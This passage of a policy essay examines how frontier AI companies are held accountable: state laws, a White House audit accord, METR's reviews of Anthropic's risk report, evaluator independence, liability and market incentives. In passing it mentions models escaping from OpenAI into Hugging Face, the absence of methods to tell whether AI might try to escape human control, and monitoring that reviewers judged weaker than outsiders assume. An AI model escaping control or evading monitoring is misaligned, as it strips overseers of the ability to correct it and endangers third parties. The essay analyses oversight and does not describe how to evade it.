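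California can also fine a company for breaking its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the company writes the framework and can rewrite it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner. Calvin said that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. He also said it had written a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, with nothing binding on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. That may be true, but a ministry can't usually choose which of its own rules a court will enforce.

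The companies also help shape the laws, much as France's nuclear industry advised the government on how many reactors to build. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications and trade secrets addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Yet a draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 would have overridden significant parts of state law.

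### What the public can see

The frameworks and reports on new models are public, but the most revealing records often aren't. The California Legislature exempted incident reports, employees' reports and assessments of internal use from the state's public records law. From 2027, state agencies must publish annual summaries, but according to ZwillGen, a law firm, these will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which company was responsible.

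Companies sometimes disclose more than this. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's admission that filters against bioweapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. In the same report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of one risk from "very low" to "low". Few ministries volunteer such information, but a company that discloses it voluntarily can also stop doing so.

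Employees are therefore an important source of information. California bans developers from silencing or punishing covered staff who report serious dangers to the authorities, and Illinois requires an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates for the person who complained. But whistleblowers who sue under California's law, SB 53, can win only court orders and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Someone who gives up valuable shares to report a danger would get no compensation for them under that law.

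### Auditors by 31 December

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The vice president presented it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The accord set no deadlines at first. The companies have since agreed that by 31 December they will form safety-monitoring teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards and "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company could meet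 the December deadline for hiring them by signing a contract.

Illinois will go further in 2028, when large developers must pay for an independent audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publishing the results. But the developer still chooses its auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

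Auditors also need accepted standards, such as the rules accountants use to check a company's books. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standard claims that an outsider could verify. An audit can confirm that a company followed its procedure without showing that the procedure works.

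### What METR could and couldn't do

On 20 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published one of the most detailed outside judgements so far. It examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, but did neither.

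METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such damage. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would detect a higher risk. The reviewers also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

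METR's judgement was useful, and unwelcome for a company that says it puts safety first. But METR couldn't demand more evidence, order better monitoring or delay a model. Anthropic explained itself and METR passed judgement, but only others could impose consequences.

METR has since gained better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would see the company's information much as employees do, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. METR's November report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

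METR was allowed to disclose that this had happened, just as the French audit court could publish EDF's refusal to provide its forecasts. But the court, unlike METR, could begin without the permission of the organization it was examining. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers must largely trust METR on this, since they can't see much of the evidence.

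### Do the evaluators belong to the same group?

French nuclear inspectors often came from the same corps as people in the industry. AI evaluators have no corps, but many of them know one another. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation after the investigation ended. Christiano has worked at OpenAI, founded the research centre from which METR grew, and led AI safety work at a US government institute. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

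SE Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that about 35 people can't watch a company of thousands, and that free use of AI models is worth money even though METR takes no cash from the companies. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

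AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have built these models are best able to judge them. Both points are fair. If everyone with a friend at Anthropic were barred from evaluating models, the remaining evaluators could be independent but easy to fool.

METR's published conclusions are some evidence against the suspicion that friendship makes it lenient. Besides its criticisms in October, METR had said in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. But nobody has compared evaluators who have close ties to a company with others judging the same evidence. Nor does anyone seem to have tracked whether people who hope to join a company treat it more gently. The same gap makes capture hard to measure in France.

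There is better evidence that METR's need for access affects its work, because METR has admitted it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It says any of the four could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It attributed some of its choices to the need for good working relationships.

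An evaluator with no friends in the industry would have the same problem if it could enter a company only by invitation. France's nuclear regulator could make EDF repair bad welds, despite similar ties, because the law gave it that power. A legal right of access would probably do more for AI evaluators' independence than a ban on friendships. It would also help to require that someone other than the company choose and pay the evaluators. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company, but Anthropic decides who meets those criteria.

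### Courts, personal liability and changing jobs

Courts don't routinely review a company's decision to release a model, and the company, unlike the European Commission, doesn't have to give the public a reasoned decision that anyone could appeal. Companies are better protected against governments than the public is against companies. Anthropic could go to court over its dispute with the Pentagon, and companies can challenge the Commission's AI Act fines in EU courts.

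Individual staff face even less legal risk. Matsumura Akihito's conviction in the Japanese blood case rested on his failure to use his official powers. An AI researcher who approves a risky model has no such powers, so a prosecutor would need to prove an ordinary offence such as fraud. People seeking damages usually sue the company, because it has more money and is generally liable for what its employees do at work. Top executives are sometimes sued too, though. In 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued both OpenAI and Altman.

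British banking rules show one way to hold individuals inside private companies to account. Since 2016 banks have had to give each senior manager a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. In 2018 they fined the chief executive of Barclays £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. A similar rule could make one named executive responsible for safety testing at an AI company. It should probably not cover junior researchers, who might put fewer doubts in writing if they feared a fine.

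The French limits on changing employer would be hard to copy because California has long refused to enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. A researcher can therefore leave one AI company for another almost at once. A company can dismiss someone for carelessness, but a rival can still hire them, because no professional body can bar them from the field the way a medical council can bar a doctor. This freedom also lets staff resign in protest without giving up their careers. A waiting period makes more sense for evaluators and government officials, who might judge a company favourably in the hope of a job there, than for staff moving between companies.

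### Does the market do the job better?

Some people would rely less on these checks because, as Weber noticed, businesses suffer for their mistakes more often than officials do. Customers can leave an AI company in a day, whereas voters wait years and then judge a government on everything at once. Rivals have good reason to publicise a company's mistakes, and people it harms can sue. A private owner would have been less likely than the French state to give Jean-Yves Haberer another institution to run after Crédit Lyonnais.

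This argument is strong where customers bear the harm and can recognise it. A company whose model writes bad code will lose customers to one with a better model. But Hugging Face could not have protected itself from OpenAI's escaped models by switching to another supplier. People who aren't customers can't discipline a company by refusing to buy, and some of the gravest dangers, such as a new disease, would mostly affect people who had never used the model.

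Lawsuits give outsiders some protection, but only up to what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a release that would earn it $5 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage to everyone is:

0.01 × $1,000bn = $10bn

The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only:

0.01 × $100bn = $1bn

The company would therefore gain from a release that did more harm than good overall. Its staff risk even less, since most could find another job. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but an insurer also has limited funds and would need a reliable estimate of the risk.

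A White House official told Curi that companies worried about their models have "every right, reason and ability" to slow them down. They have the right and the ability, but they have less reason to when a rival may take their customers and strangers would bear most of the damage. Elections are a slow and crude way to discipline officials, but they give a vote to people who aren't the companies' customers.
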